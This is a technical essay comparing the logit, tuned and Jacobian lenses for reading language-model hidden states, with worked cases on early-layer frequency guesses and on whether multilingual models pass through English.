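According to Barez and colleagues, the logit lens and tuned lens mainly estimate which token the model will predict next, whereas the Jacobian lens describes how the current state influences the model's output. This difference can change which token ranks first.

Suppose that one coordinate, x, is 1 when a text is about Mars and 0 otherwise, and that 1% of positions are about Mars. The later layers keep x, which serves as the logit of "Mars". They also compute a logit for "red", equal to 10 × (x − 0.5) when x is above 0.5 and to zero otherwise. For a hidden state with x = 1, and leaving out the normalisation, the readouts are:

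| Readout | Logit of "Mars" | Logit of "red" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 1 | 0 |
| Tuned lens | 1 | 5 |
| Jacobian lens | 1 | 0.1 |
| Final output | 1 | 5 |

The tuned lens can match the final output exactly by multiplying x by 5 to get the logit of "red", so it shows "red" before any layer has computed it. The Jacobian lens averages the slope of the "red" logit over all positions. The slope is 10 at the 1% of positions about Mars and 0 at the rest, where x = 0 and a tiny change doesn't reach the threshold. The average is 0.1, so "Mars" stays the top token.

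However, the Jacobian lens can also skip ahead. If half of the positions used to compute it were about Mars, the average slope would be 5 and the lens would also rank "red" first. It does better in this example partly because the later computation rarely switches on in ordinary text.

Yan and colleagues explain that if hidden states followed a Gaussian distribution (a multidimensional bell curve), the average Jacobian would equal the matrix that best predicts the final hidden states by least squares. A tuned lens is also a linear fit to the output, but it minimises KL divergence rather than squared error. Real hidden states are not Gaussian, since a few of their coordinates are very large. In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the average Jacobian and the least-squares matrix differed most in early layers, where the remaining computation is also hardest to approximate with any single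 matrix.

### Six tests with known intermediate concepts

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the three lenses most directly. Anthropic's researchers wrote six sets of prompts in which Claude has to work out a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The sets covered multi-hop questions, multilingual prompts, associations, arithmetic with several operations, rhyming poetry and spelling mistakes.

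*R-lens*, a later post on a modified Jacobian lens, gives examples from similar sets. A description of a person who can't buy groceries without strangers holding up their phones should evoke "fame", and the misspelling "resturant" should evoke "restaurant". After a line of verse that ends in "fog", the model might plan to rhyme with "dog".

For each prompt, Anthropic's researchers chose one position and checked whether the intermediate concept was among the top k tokens at any layer. Pass@k is the share of concepts that were. If 40 of 50 concepts reach the top ten at some layer, pass@10 is 0.8. They computed pass@k for a range of k values and summarised it as the area under the curve, with k on a logarithmic scale. A lens that always ranked the concept first would score 1.

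The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for multi-hop questions and associations but large for the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets, the researchers read the hidden state at a full stop or a line break, where the next token reveals little about the concept.

Using several cut-offs makes this comparison more reliable than a single top-ten count. But counting a success at any layer favours lenses whose top tokens change from layer to layer. Across 25 layers, a lens can have up to 250 different tokens in its top ten, while one that repeats its prediction at every layer has far fewer. Random tokens from a large vocabulary would rarely match the concept, so these extra chances to match can't explain the whole difference, but tokens loosely related to the prompt might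 match more often.

The ranking changes when the task is to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens did best at every depth, as expected from its training. The Jacobian lens did worst, with a higher KL divergence than the logit lens through most of the model. The researchers call this "a feature rather than a defect" because they are looking for concepts that the model uses but may not output. A low KL divergence from the final output is therefore a poor reason to choose a lens for finding intermediate steps. Interventions along the lens directions also favoured the Jacobian lens.

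The choice of lens matters most in the middle of the model. With layers renumbered from 0 to 100, the three lenses rarely agreed on the top token up to layer 33, and none gave meaningful words there, though the tuned lens still predicted the output better because of its constant term. From about layer 38 to 58, the Jacobian lens began to show intermediate concepts that the logit lens missed. The Jacobian and logit lenses then became more alike up to about layer 92, while the tuned lens continued to show the likely output. In the last few layers, all three converged on the next token.

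### Three accounts of one answer

Anthropic's researchers also plotted the top token at each layer for six individual prompts. One was the multi-hop question mentioned earlier, which the model answers by identifying Mars and then its colour.

| Lens | What the plot shows | What a reader might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58, then "Mars" and "red" | The model begins to work on the question in its upper half |
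| Tuned lens | "red" from layer 38 onwards | The model has the answer by layer 38 |
| Jacobian lens | "color", then "Mars", then "red" | The model works through the question step by step |

The rows come from the same run of the model, so at most one of these conclusions is right. The Jacobian lens gives the order a person would expect, which makes its explanation appealing but doesn't prove it. The logit lens matches the Jacobian lens in the upper layers, so the two differ mainly in earlier layers.

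"Mars" still appears in some layers of the tuned lens, ranked below the predicted output. The researchers suspect that the tuned lens predicts from early layers what type of token the answer will be and then shows the most likely token of that type. In that case, "red" at layer 38 could be a guess based on the form of the question. Asking about a planet of another colour would help test this, since a guess based only on the form should still be "red".

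The tuned lens behaved similarly on other prompts. It showed the next letter in a fluorescent protein's sequence, and blank space on a poem and a face drawn with text characters. But the researchers chose the six prompts to illustrate the lenses' known failures, so the plots don't show how often those failures occur. The lenses also sometimes differed only slightly. On a multilingual prompt, the Jacobian and logit lenses both showed "opposite" and then "big" or "large", and the Jacobian lens added only "Chinese", one layer earlier.

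### When a correlation changes sign

The choice of lens can reverse a statistical result. Belrose and colleagues used the logit lens and the tuned lens to estimate how difficult individual examples were for Pythia 12B. They defined an example's prediction depth as the number of layers after which the top answer stops changing, and compared it with the training step at which the model's top answer to that example became fixed. They identified that step using 143 snapshots of the model taken during training.

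If difficult examples take longer to learn and need more layers, prediction depth and learning time should rise together. The table lists the rank correlation between them for all 11 tasks.

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| QQP | 0.585 | −0.340 |
| QNLI | 0.409 | −0.099 |
| SST-2 | 0.555 | 0.292 |
| LogiQA | 0.498 | 0.277 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.577 | 0.500 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.547 | 0.485 |
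| PiQA | 0.660 | 0.620 |
| SciQ | 0.530 | 0.505 |
| WinoGrande | 0.517 | 0.537 |
| MNLI | 0.395 | 0.435 |
| RTE | 0.156 | 0.347 |

On QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing, a researcher using the tuned lens would conclude that examples the model learned late need more layers, while one using the logit lens would conclude that they need fewer. The correlation between how late an example is learned and how many layers it needs also changes sign on QNLI, which tests whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, although the negative correlation there is weak.

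The tuned lens had the higher correlation on eight tasks, which Belrose and colleagues treat as evidence in its favor. This assumes that examples learned late need more layers. Earlier work found such a relationship in image classifiers, but if we choose the lens by assuming the relationship also holds in language models, the resulting correlation can't confirm that it does.

Another reason for caution is that the model answered only 53.0% of QNLI examples correctly, when guessing would give about 50%. "Learned" here means that the answer stopped changing, whether or not it was right.

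The logit lens's bias towards certain tokens might explain the negative correlations. Suppose it favours "no" at most layers. Examples that the model ends up answering "no" will then seem to settle at early layers, and those it answers "yes" will seem to settle at late ones. If the model answered "yes" to almost everything at the start of training, the "no" examples were also the last to become fixed during training. This would produce a negative correlation even if all the examples were equally difficult. Calculating the correlation separately for each final answer would show whether this happened.

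### The Jacobian lens on GPT-2

The Jacobian lens did much worse in a small replication on GPT-2 than in Anthropic's tests on Claude. On 60 prompts, it ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 of GPT-2 Small's intermediate layers. The token's median rank under the Jacobian lens was in the thousands in early layers, compared with at most 43 under the logit lens. Computing the matrices from 150 texts instead of 30 didn't change the outcome.

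Skipping the first 32 positions of each text improved the average of the early layers' median ranks from 8,320 to 408, but the Jacobian lens still did not win at any of the 11 layers. In GPT-2 Medium, it lost at 22 of 23 layers and practically tied at the other.

These results are consistent with Anthropic's, in which the Jacobian lens was also the worst of the three at predicting Claude's next token. They also show how much worse the Jacobian lens can be, and that researchers who want GPT-2's next-token prediction should prefer the logit lens.

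Another part of the replication is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's account. At layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at predicting each of the next five tokens, by about 8 to 9 nats, or a factor of roughly 3,000 to 8,000 in probability. In GPT-2 Medium, the gap grew from 5.0 nats for the nearest token to 7.3 for the furthest. The Jacobian lens averages effects on later outputs, so it should have an advantage in predicting tokens further ahead.

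Part of this gap could come from poor calibration. The Jacobian lens has no constants or training target to calibrate its probabilities, so it may give very low probabilities even to words it ranks fairly well. The measure also rewards predicting the words of a particular text, while the lens averages over many texts. Still, if the lens reveals what the model is likely to output later, it should have some advantage over the logit lens on later tokens, but it showed none.

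The replication didn't test intermediate concepts, which are the main reason to use a Jacobian lens. It also covered only two small models from a family on which the logit lens works unusually well. Testing larger GPT-2 models and small models from other families, on questions they can answer, would show whether size or model family explains the results.

The benefit of a fitted lens can be small in larger models too. Petrowitsch and colleagues used several lenses to look for hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had added to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They applied the lenses to the differences in weights and hidden states between this model and the original. For the weight differences, the Jacobian lens improved the median rank of a telltale word across layers in 10 of 12 settings. But it rarely improved the word's rank after they combined the layers, because it also raised the ranks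 of the same unrelated words at many layers. The results for the hidden-state differences were mixed. Replacing the logit lens with a tuned lens also made little difference in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026).

### What an outside reviewer found

Anthropic invited a public review of its paper from a researcher who planned to use the Jacobian lens on Google's Gemini models. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, the reviewer agrees that the Jacobian lens works better than the logit lens, but expects it to miss some concepts, show others that the model isn't using, and give noisy directions even for those it finds. The reviewer recommends using it more to generate hypotheses than to confirm them, and asks for data on its false positive rate.

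The reviewer attributes most of the lens's advantage over the logit lens to measuring effects on later positions. At the name "Michael Jordan", for example, "basketball" is an unlikely next word but may well come up later in the text. In Anthropic's tests, versions that measured only the effect on the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens. This makes the lens's poor GPT-2 result on later tokens more awkward, since they should be its main strength. Yan and colleagues' result for Qwen3-8B suggests that the contribution of later positions may also vary between models.

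The reviewer and two colleagues then tried to reproduce the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 texts to compute the lens. They wrote new prompts to suit the model's abilities, with these results:

- **Multilingual prompts and spelling mistakes** replicated.
- **Associations** scored poorly, but the reviewer counted them as a success after inspecting examples, because related words ranked well and the scoring allowed only one correct answer.
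- **Multi-hop questions** first seemed to show a weak effect, but swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept.
- **Poetry and arithmetic** failed to replicate.

The reviewer suggests that the failures could come from mistakes in the replication or a less capable model. Both explanations are plausible, but the result is a partial replication. The decision on associations also relied on judgement after the scores were known. For now, the evidence that the lens finds planned rhymes or steps in arithmetic is stronger for Claude than for open models.

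### How much of the early noise comes from the lens

The Jacobian lens's noise in early layers may come from the lens rather than the model, and *R-lens* gives some evidence for this.

A modified Jacobian lens keeps the model and the readout formula but calculates the matrices differently. For instance, it treats the divisor in each normalisation as a constant, which is meant to stop errors from building up on the way back through many layers. In a question about the country where sushi originated, the modified lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" from layer 2, compared with layer 14 for the ordinary Jacobian lens. In a question about Michael Jordan's sport, it showed "basketball" at layer 4 instead of layer 20. The improvement tended to grow with model size, and the smallest models showed none.

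Since the hidden states were the same, at least some of the noise must come from the ordinary lens. But the model may not have retrieved "Japan" by layer 2, because the matrix summarises what all the later layers usually do. If they usually turn "sushi" into "Japan", the lens can show "Japan" while the hidden state contains little more than the word "sushi". The modified lens is therefore useful for finding related concepts, but less reliable for identifying the layer at which the model retrieves them.

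The J++-lens, a further variant, shows how easily designers' goals can shape a fitted lens. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe a method that sorts hidden states into eight groups, computes an average Jacobian for each group, and combines the Jacobians using weights fitted to bring out known intermediate concepts. Success on similar questions is then partly a result of training, so a fair test needs kinds of tasks that were not used in the fitting.

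### Choosing a lens for a question

Anthropic's researchers say that the tuned lens gave them no useful information beyond that from the other two lenses. But they were looking for intermediate concepts, and the tuned lens can be useful when the path towards the output matters. Belrose and colleagues used it to detect prompts that contained an instruction to give a wrong answer, by recording how the probabilities of the possible answers changed across layers and looking for unusual patterns.

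On QNLI, one version of this detector scored 1.00 with the tuned lens, separating normal and altered prompts perfectly, and 0.68 with the logit lens, where 0.5 is guessing. The tuned lens wasn't better on every task, and a simpler method that used hidden states without converting them into words also scored 1.00 on QNLI. These results support using the tuned lens to follow predictions, but they don't show that detecting altered prompts requires a lens.

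| Question | Lens to start with | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| What would the model output if the later layers added nothing? | Logit lens | Drift can hide information in earlier layers |
| How well can an affine map predict the final output from this layer? | Tuned lens | The map may supply an answer that the model hasn't computed yet |
| Which unspoken concepts might the model be using? | Jacobian lens | It can miss concepts whose effects vary between texts, and show irrelevant ones |

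Plotting the logit lens beside the Jacobian lens is worthwhile in a study of intermediate concepts, because the logit lens takes almost no extra work and often shows the same concepts in the upper layers. When a concept appears in both plots, the evidence for it depends less on the fitted matrix. A concept that appears only with the Jacobian lens may be a real discovery at a depth where the logit lens fails, but it needs more support before a paper treats it as a step in the model's reasoning.

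## Worked case: do early layers guess common words?

A tuned lens tends to show words like "the" and "of" in a model's early layers. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that the model begins with a statistical guess and refines it as it gathers context. But the common words could also come from the lens, which adds a fitted constant to every hidden state.

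### The frequency result

Gupta and colleagues studied GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They cut paragraphs from English Wikipedia at random word boundaries and recorded the tuned lens's top prediction for the next token at each layer. They also sorted the vocabulary into four groups by how often each token occurs in Wikipedia.

| Group | Share of Wikipedia text |
|---|---|
| 10 commonest tokens | 23–25% |
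| Next 90 | 16–20% |
| Next 900 | 16–21% |
| All others | 35–40% |

In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top guesses at the first layer but about a third of the final ones. Tokens outside the 1,000 most common made up about 10% of the early guesses and around 40% of the final ones. The other three models showed a similar trend.

Pythia's first-layer guess usually differed from its final prediction. The two differed about 80% of the time when the guess was one of the ten most common tokens, and almost every time when it was outside the 100 most common.

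Gupta and colleagues attribute this to how little information early layers have. Attention has had few layers to gather context, and the MLPs that store facts are mostly in the middle of the model. Without context, the best guess for the next word is a common one, and they argue that training leads the model to guess this way.

### How a constant could produce the same heatmap

The tuned lens computes softmax(W_U norm(Ah + b)), where A is the fitted matrix and b is the constant. If b is much larger than Ah, the readout will be nearly the same for every text. Training would then make this readout resemble the model's average prediction, in which common words have the highest probabilities.

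Anthropic's researchers found signs of this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the layers, the token directions of the tuned lens and the logit lens had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, yet the two lenses gave very different readouts. When the researchers removed the tuned lens's constant, the KL divergence between the readouts fell to almost zero. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* concludes that the tuned lens's matrix does practically nothing in these layers and that the tuned lens predicts better than the logit lens only because of its constant, "which means it is ignoring the input".

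The constant can be responsible for a readout even when the top word varies. Suppose the constant alone gives "the" a probability of 5%, "of" 3% and some rare word 0.01%. The logit of "the" is only 0.5 above that of "of" but 6.2 above that of the rare word. If a hidden state adds 1 to the logit of "of", the top token changes from "the" to "of". So even if the hidden states contribute only small and meaningless differences, the heatmap will show a changing selection of common words that looks like a series of guesses about the text.

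The constant could also affect another of Gupta and colleagues' findings, that models settle on function words before content words. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. But a lens that shows "the" at most positions will be right early whenever the final prediction is "the". Grouping the results by final prediction hides the positions where the same early guess was wrong.

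### Gupta and colleagues' defence

Gupta and colleagues considered whether the lens might be biased towards common words, and they give four reasons to think that it isn't.

They averaged each token's probability over many texts and compared the early layers with the final output. The tuned lens's averages matched the final ones, while the logit lens gave common tokens far too little probability in early layers. They conclude that the tuned lens doesn't give common words extra probability.

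This test measures what Belrose and colleagues call bias. A readout that ignores the text can have almost no bias if it outputs the model's average prediction for every text.

The averages can match even when the top guesses are very different:

| | Probability of "the" | Average | How often "the" ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 5% at every position | 5% | 100% |
| Final layer | 60% at 8% of positions, 0.2% elsewhere | 5% | 8% |

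If every other token stays below 5% in the early layer, "the" is the top guess there 12 times as often as in the later layer, although both layers give it the same total probability. Any readout with an uncertain prediction will tend to rank common words first, so the drop from 75% to a third doesn't show where the uncertainty comes from.

**Only the early layers show the effect.** Gupta and colleagues argue that a bias in the lens should appear at every layer, because they trained the lenses for all layers with the same loss. But a lens depends less on its constant where the hidden state contains more information it can use, so a constant that serves as a fallback would also matter most in the early layers.

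In their most direct test, Gupta and colleagues trained new tuned lenses in which "the" contributed a thousandth as much to the loss as before, so that it influenced training about as much as a token from the third group. In Pythia-6.9B, "the" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers, while tokens from the third group appeared much less often. They conclude that the preference for "the" comes from the hidden states.

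Whether the test supports this depends on how they reduced the contribution. If they multiplied the term for "the" in the KL divergence by 1/1,000, a perfectly trained lens would divide the odds of "the" by 1,000 at every position, even where the hidden state clearly pointed to "the". If "the" still survived as a guess, that would mean training failed to separate it from other tokens, which could happen whether the preference came from the constant or from the hidden states. If they instead skipped most positions where the model predicted "the", the remaining positions would still include many where "the" was a close second, and the lens could learn a constant that favours "the" from those.

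Kobayashi and colleagues found that in GPT-2 and BERT, a single direction in the output space largely sorts tokens by frequency. If Pythia has a similar direction, training on "of", "and" and other common tokens would push the constant along it and raise "the" as well, even if the weight of "the" were reduced. Reducing the weight of one token therefore can't rule out a constant that encodes word frequency in general.

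A replication should also check which token was down-weighted. In the caption to these results, "the" is token 262, which is its ID in GPT-2's vocabulary, but the plotted model is Pythia, which has a different vocabulary. This may just be a mistake in the caption.

With the logit lens, rare tokens dominate the early layers, so the frequency result disappears. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's known problems with early hidden states, and to the size of the rarest group, which contains tens of thousands of tokens and would dominate if the readout were mostly noise. Both points are reasonable, but the frequency result would also disappear if the constant supplies the common words, because the logit lens doesn't have that constant.

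### Evidence that the text has some influence

The finding about the constant comes from Claude, which Gupta and colleagues didn't study, and Anthropic's researchers didn't report the same test on Pythia. Some of Gupta and colleagues' own numbers suggest that the output of Pythia's lens depends at least partly on the text.

When the first layer guessed one of the ten most common tokens, its guess matched the final prediction about 20% of the time. If those guesses were unrelated to the text, the match rate could be no higher than the share of final predictions made up by the most common token. The ten tokens together made up only about a third of final predictions, so one of them would need to account for most of that third to reach 20%. This is possible but unlikely, since "the" makes up only 4–5% of the Wikipedia text.

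The accuracy of a tuned lens gives another way to check. *Darkness Visible* (2026) measured how often the lens's top token was correct in a 12-layer model:

| Read after | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Input vectors only | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| First layer | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Fifth layer | 5.9% | 12.6% |
| Last layer | 39.0% | 39.0% |

If "the" is about as common in that text as in Wikipedia, always guessing "the" would be right 4–5% of the time. The tuned lens does no better than this on the input vectors, even though it is five times as accurate as the logit lens there. After the first layer, it is about twice as accurate as always guessing "the", so it must be using something about the text.

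These early predictions may depend only on the current word. In one of the paper's examples, the current word is "Abraham" and the model settles on "Lincoln" after the first layer. Similarly, "the" often follows words like "of" and "in".

### Splitting the readout into three parts

A researcher could find out what produces the common words in Pythia without training anything, because the lenses' matrices and constants are public. Gupta and colleagues took the lenses from AlignmentResearch's *tuned-lens* collection on Hugging Face.

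Let h̄ be the average hidden state at a layer over many texts, leaving out the atypical first position of each text. The vector that the lens passes to the final normalisation is then the sum of three parts:

Ah + b = b + Ah̄ + A(h − h̄)

| Part | What it contains | What it means if this part favours common words |
|---|---|---|
| b | The lens's constant | The lens supplies them |
| Ah̄ | What the hidden states at this layer have in common | The model may have a fixed preference for them |
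| A(h − h̄) | What is particular to this text | The preference depends on the text |

If the researcher normalises all three parts using the spread of the whole vector, the lead of "the" over any other token is exactly the sum of the parts' contributions plus a fixed contribution from the offset in Pythia's final normalisation.

The simplest first step is to set b to zero and count the top tokens again. If the ten most common tokens fall from 75% of the first-layer guesses to a few percent, the frequency result depends on b. If they stay near 75%, b can't be the main cause.

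Removing b isn't enough to show that the text matters, because Ah̄ is also the same for every text. The researcher should also apply the complete lens to h̄, which gives the readout for a hidden state that isn't specific to any text. If this produces the same common words that rank highest in the heatmap, most of the heatmap can be explained without the individual texts. A preference for common words in Ah̄ would still need careful interpretation, since training can produce a matrix that turns any shared vector into such a preference. This is less of a concern if A is close to the identity, as in Claude's early layers.

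The last step is to measure how much the readout changes with the text. Counting the different top tokens across prompts can reveal a readout that barely changes. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a Jacobian lens keeping only its largest 1% of entries beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but it produced only nine different top tokens across 60 prompts, all filler such as commas and spaces.

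A count is less informative when several tokens are nearly tied. Suppose a readout gives two words probabilities of 60% and 40% for half of all texts, and 40% and 60% for the other half. Each word ranks first for half the texts, but the average KL divergence between a single readout and the average readout is only 0.03 bits. This divergence would be zero if the readout were the same for every text, so it is a better measure of how much the text matters.

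A researcher can test whether the changes are useful by shuffling the final predictions. They compare each text's first-layer guess with its own final prediction, then with the final prediction for a randomly chosen other text. If the guesses match 20% of the time for the same text and 6% for a different one, the difference of 14 percentage points comes from information about the text. If both figures are 20%, the matches come from word frequencies alone.

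### What the state supports and what the model does

Even if the text turned out to have almost no influence on Pythia's early readouts, this could mean two things. An early hidden state might support only a guess based on word frequency, so that no readout could do better, or the model might make such a guess and later revise it. Gupta and colleagues argue for both, but the two claims need different evidence.

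The first claim is too strong if it covers every possible readout. An early hidden state contains at least the current word, which is often enough to beat a frequency guess, as with "Abraham". *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* gives more examples. At the word "Verona", its modified Jacobian lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, where the ordinary Jacobian lens ranked it below 1,000. The post also tested whether such directions affect the model's answers, using 30 questions with an intermediate step. Removing the modified lens's direction for the intermediate concept from the first half of the layers usually reduced accuracy more than removing the directions found by the other lenses. The post used different models from Gupta and colleagues' four, and finding a related concept isn't the same as predicting the next word, but the results are evidence against the view that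 early hidden states contain little useful information.

A tuned lens may miss such information because its matrices start at the identity and get little training. *LatentLens* (2026), a study of how language models represent images, points out that the weight decay in Belrose and colleagues' recipe also pulls the matrices back towards the identity. If Anthropic's researchers used a similar recipe, the nearly unchanged matrices in Claude's early layers could partly result from how the lens was trained. Their result would then show that this lens ignores the input, but a different lens might still use it.

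The second claim requires the preference for common words to be in the model, but the constant b is not in the model because no layer of Pythia computes it. Since b stands in for the later layers, common words that come from it may reflect a preference that the model adds only later, even though the heatmap shows them at the first layer. Kobayashi and colleagues found something like this in BERT's base model, where hidden states were almost perpendicular to the frequency direction until the final normalisation added its offset.

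Gupta and colleagues' argument that guessing common words is the best strategy applies better to the tuned lens than to the model. Pretraining scores only the final output, so it doesn't directly train early layers to hold a good guess. The tuned lens is trained to make the best prediction it can from each layer, and when it can extract little from a hidden state, that prediction is a list of common words.

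To show that the model makes the guess, researchers would have to change the preference in an early hidden state and see whether this affects the later layers. Gupta and colleagues' patching experiment doesn't do this, since it transfers hidden states between tasks with fixed answer options.

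## Worked case: do multilingual models pass through English?

When Llama-2 translates the French word "fleur" into Chinese, the logit lens shows the English word "flower" in the middle layers, and the correct 花 replaces it only near the end. This suggests that the model translates into English first, but the heatmap alone can't establish that, because other readouts of the same kind of hidden state show less English.

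### "Flower" between "fleur" and 花

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested whether Llama-2 uses English as a pivot, an intermediate language between the input and the answer. English made up almost 90% of the model's training text and Chinese 0.13%. In the translation task, each prompt listed four words in French, German or Russian with their Chinese translations, followed by a fifth word for the model to translate. In two other tasks, the model had to repeat a Chinese word or fill in a gap in a Chinese sentence.

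"Do Llamas Work in English?" recorded the lens's probability for the correct Chinese word and for its English equivalent at each layer. In the translation and gap-filling tasks, both probabilities stayed near zero through the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply and fell again, while the Chinese word's grew slowly until the last five layers, where it rose sharply. In the 80-layer version of Llama-2, the English word had the higher probability from about layer 41 to layer 70. Mistral-7B gave similar results, as did translation into Estonian, which is rare in Llama-2's training text.

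In the repetition task, English still came first in most languages, but Chinese rose alongside it or faster. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the vocabulary may be responsible. All of their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. Part of the English phase could therefore reflect which words have their own token.

### Adding up every token that can begin a word

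A model can start writing "flower" with the whole word or with a fragment such as "f", "fl" or "flow", each with or without a space in front. Wendler and colleagues add up the probabilities of all these tokens:

P(language) = Σ P(t), over every token t that can begin the correct word in that language

For Chinese and Russian, they also included the tokens that spell out a character byte by byte. They left out words whose English version begins with the same token, such as the French "photographier" (English "photograph").

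The sum also counts some tokens that can begin other words. For example, "f" can begin "fish", and the first byte of 花 begins 4,096 different characters. The sum is therefore an upper limit on the probability that the model will write the word.

English words may also have more possible first tokens than Chinese ones, but this can't explain the English peak. Suppose eight tokens can begin "flower" and two can begin 花. If all 32,000 tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary were equally likely, the summed probabilities would be 0.025% and 0.006%, both too small to see on the plots.

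### Concepts that lie close to English words

Wendler and colleagues propose that the model's common internal language is "not English but concepts". In their account, the middle layers represent concepts, which lie closer to English words than to words in other languages because the model saw so much English in training. They don't conclude that the model literally translates into English.

A small example shows how this could produce the same heatmap. Let the first coordinate of the hidden state represent the concept of a flower and the second the language of the next word, with positive values for Chinese. In W_U, the direction of "flower" is (0.9, −0.44) and that of 花 is (0.6, 0.8). Leaving out the normalisation, the logits are:

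| Hidden state | Logit of "flower" | Logit of 花 | Top token | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 9 | 6 | "flower" | 95% |
| (10, 5) | 6.8 | 10 | 花 | 96% |

The first state contains only the concept, since its language coordinate is zero. "Flower" still ranks first because its direction is closer to the concept's direction than that of 花 is. Later layers move the language coordinate toward Chinese, and the top token in the heatmap changes from "flower" to 花, even though the language coordinate never pointed toward English.

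Wendler and colleagues support their account with token energy, a measure that compares how closely a hidden state aligns with the token directions in W_U with how closely those directions align with one another. In the 80-layer model, token energy stayed around 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30% as Chinese replaced English in the lens's output. During the low-energy phase, the lens's output was already concentrated on English words, with an entropy of only 1 to 2 bits. Most of the hidden state therefore had little effect on that output. The rest of the state could hold an abstract concept, but it could also hold context in a model that had literally translated the word, so token energy can't be used to distinguish the two accounts.

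### How the amount of English varies between models

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) applied the logit lens to four newer models as they wrote whole sentences. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the lens showed English equivalents of "eau" (water), "lac" (lake) and "soleil" (sun), but not of grammatical words such as "du".

They then had each model write 720 sentences and used GPT-4o to check whether the lens had shown an English translation or close synonym of each word. The shares for Mandarin were:

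| Model | Words with an English equivalent in the lens output |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 41% |

Aya's training covered 23 languages, the most of the four models, which fits the idea that more varied training reduces the role of English. Schut and colleagues also suggest that smaller models rely more on English, but Aya has half as many parameters as Llama and the lowest share. The absolute figures are harder to interpret because a long list of decoded words offers many chances for a match. Running the same check for an unrelated language, such as Spanish when the text is in Mandarin, would show how many matches to expect without an English pivot.

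Models trained on other mixes of languages give clearer evidence that multilingual models don't have to pass through English. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, compared Llama-2 with LLM-jp, a model trained on equal amounts of English and Japanese. When LLM-jp repeated Japanese words or filled gaps in Japanese sentences, the logit lens showed mostly Japanese and almost no English in its middle layers. English was more probable than Japanese when the answer had to be in French, but less probable when it had to be in Chinese.

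Shared characters could explain part of the Chinese result. Zhong and colleagues score a word by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens at one layer. In their example, the Japanese and Chinese words for "principle", 原則 and 原则, begin with the same character. A layer that predicts the start of the Chinese word can therefore raise the Japanese score too.

### Three readouts of the same hidden states

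In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) tested how much findings that multilingual models pass through English depend on the readout. Across up to 12 models and 27 languages, they read the same hidden states with the raw logit lens, a tuned lens and a probe of the hidden states' geometry. Each readout produces a probability distribution q over the candidate languages.

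For tasks with a known answer, they divide Wendler and colleagues' sum for each language by the total for all candidates. For ordinary text, they generate short continuations from a layer and run a language-identification program on them.

At each layer, the geometric probe fits one Gaussian per language to hidden states from at most 100 prompts in that language. It then calculates how well each Gaussian fits a new hidden state. A hidden state that resembles those from French prompts gets a high probability for French, whatever words a lens would show, because the probe doesn't use the vocabulary.

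Bayazit and colleagues define three measures:

- Dominance is the highest probability in q.
- The pivot rate is the share of prompts for which the top language differs from the language of the task.
- Agreement is the share of prompts for which two readouts have the same top language.

Suppose that, for a French prompt, the raw lens gives English 60%, French 30% and Spanish 10%, while the geometric probe gives French 80% and English and Spanish 10% each. Dominance is 0.6 for the lens and 0.8 for the probe. The prompt counts as a pivot only under the lens, so the two readouts disagree.

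These measures need care. The lowest possible dominance depends on the number of candidate languages and is 0.11 with nine but 0.05 with 21. Dividing by the total can also make a negligible signal look strong. If the probabilities of the tokens that begin the English answer total 0.03% and those for the French answer total 0.01%, q is 75% for English. Curves of the undivided sums, which Bayazit and colleagues also plot, avoid this problem.

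On 882 exam-style questions in ten languages other than English, the raw lens gave English more weight than the tuned lens or the geometric probe did, and those two favoured the language of the question. The gap between the raw lens and the geometric probe was especially clear 50–75% of the way through the layers, and in models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1. In Apertus, the most multilingual family tested, both readouts gave English little weight in the late layers.

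The geometric probe still showed some signs of a pivot, and its results varied between models. The second column gives each model's accuracy on a multilingual exam benchmark, which Bayazit and colleagues use to rank multilingual ability.

| Model | Accuracy | Dominance under the geometric probe | Pivots under the geometric probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27.7% | Falls early, then recovers | To English and other languages |
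| Aya-23-8B | 40.1% | Falls early, then recovers | Temporary rise in pivots to English |
| Apertus-8B | 53.1% | Low until a late rise | Almost all to languages other than English |

OLMo-2-7B had an accuracy of 33.8% and high dominance through nearly all its layers. Although its training centred on English, its hidden states for different languages stayed in separate regions. A model can therefore depend heavily on English training text without its hidden states for different languages merging into an English-like region.

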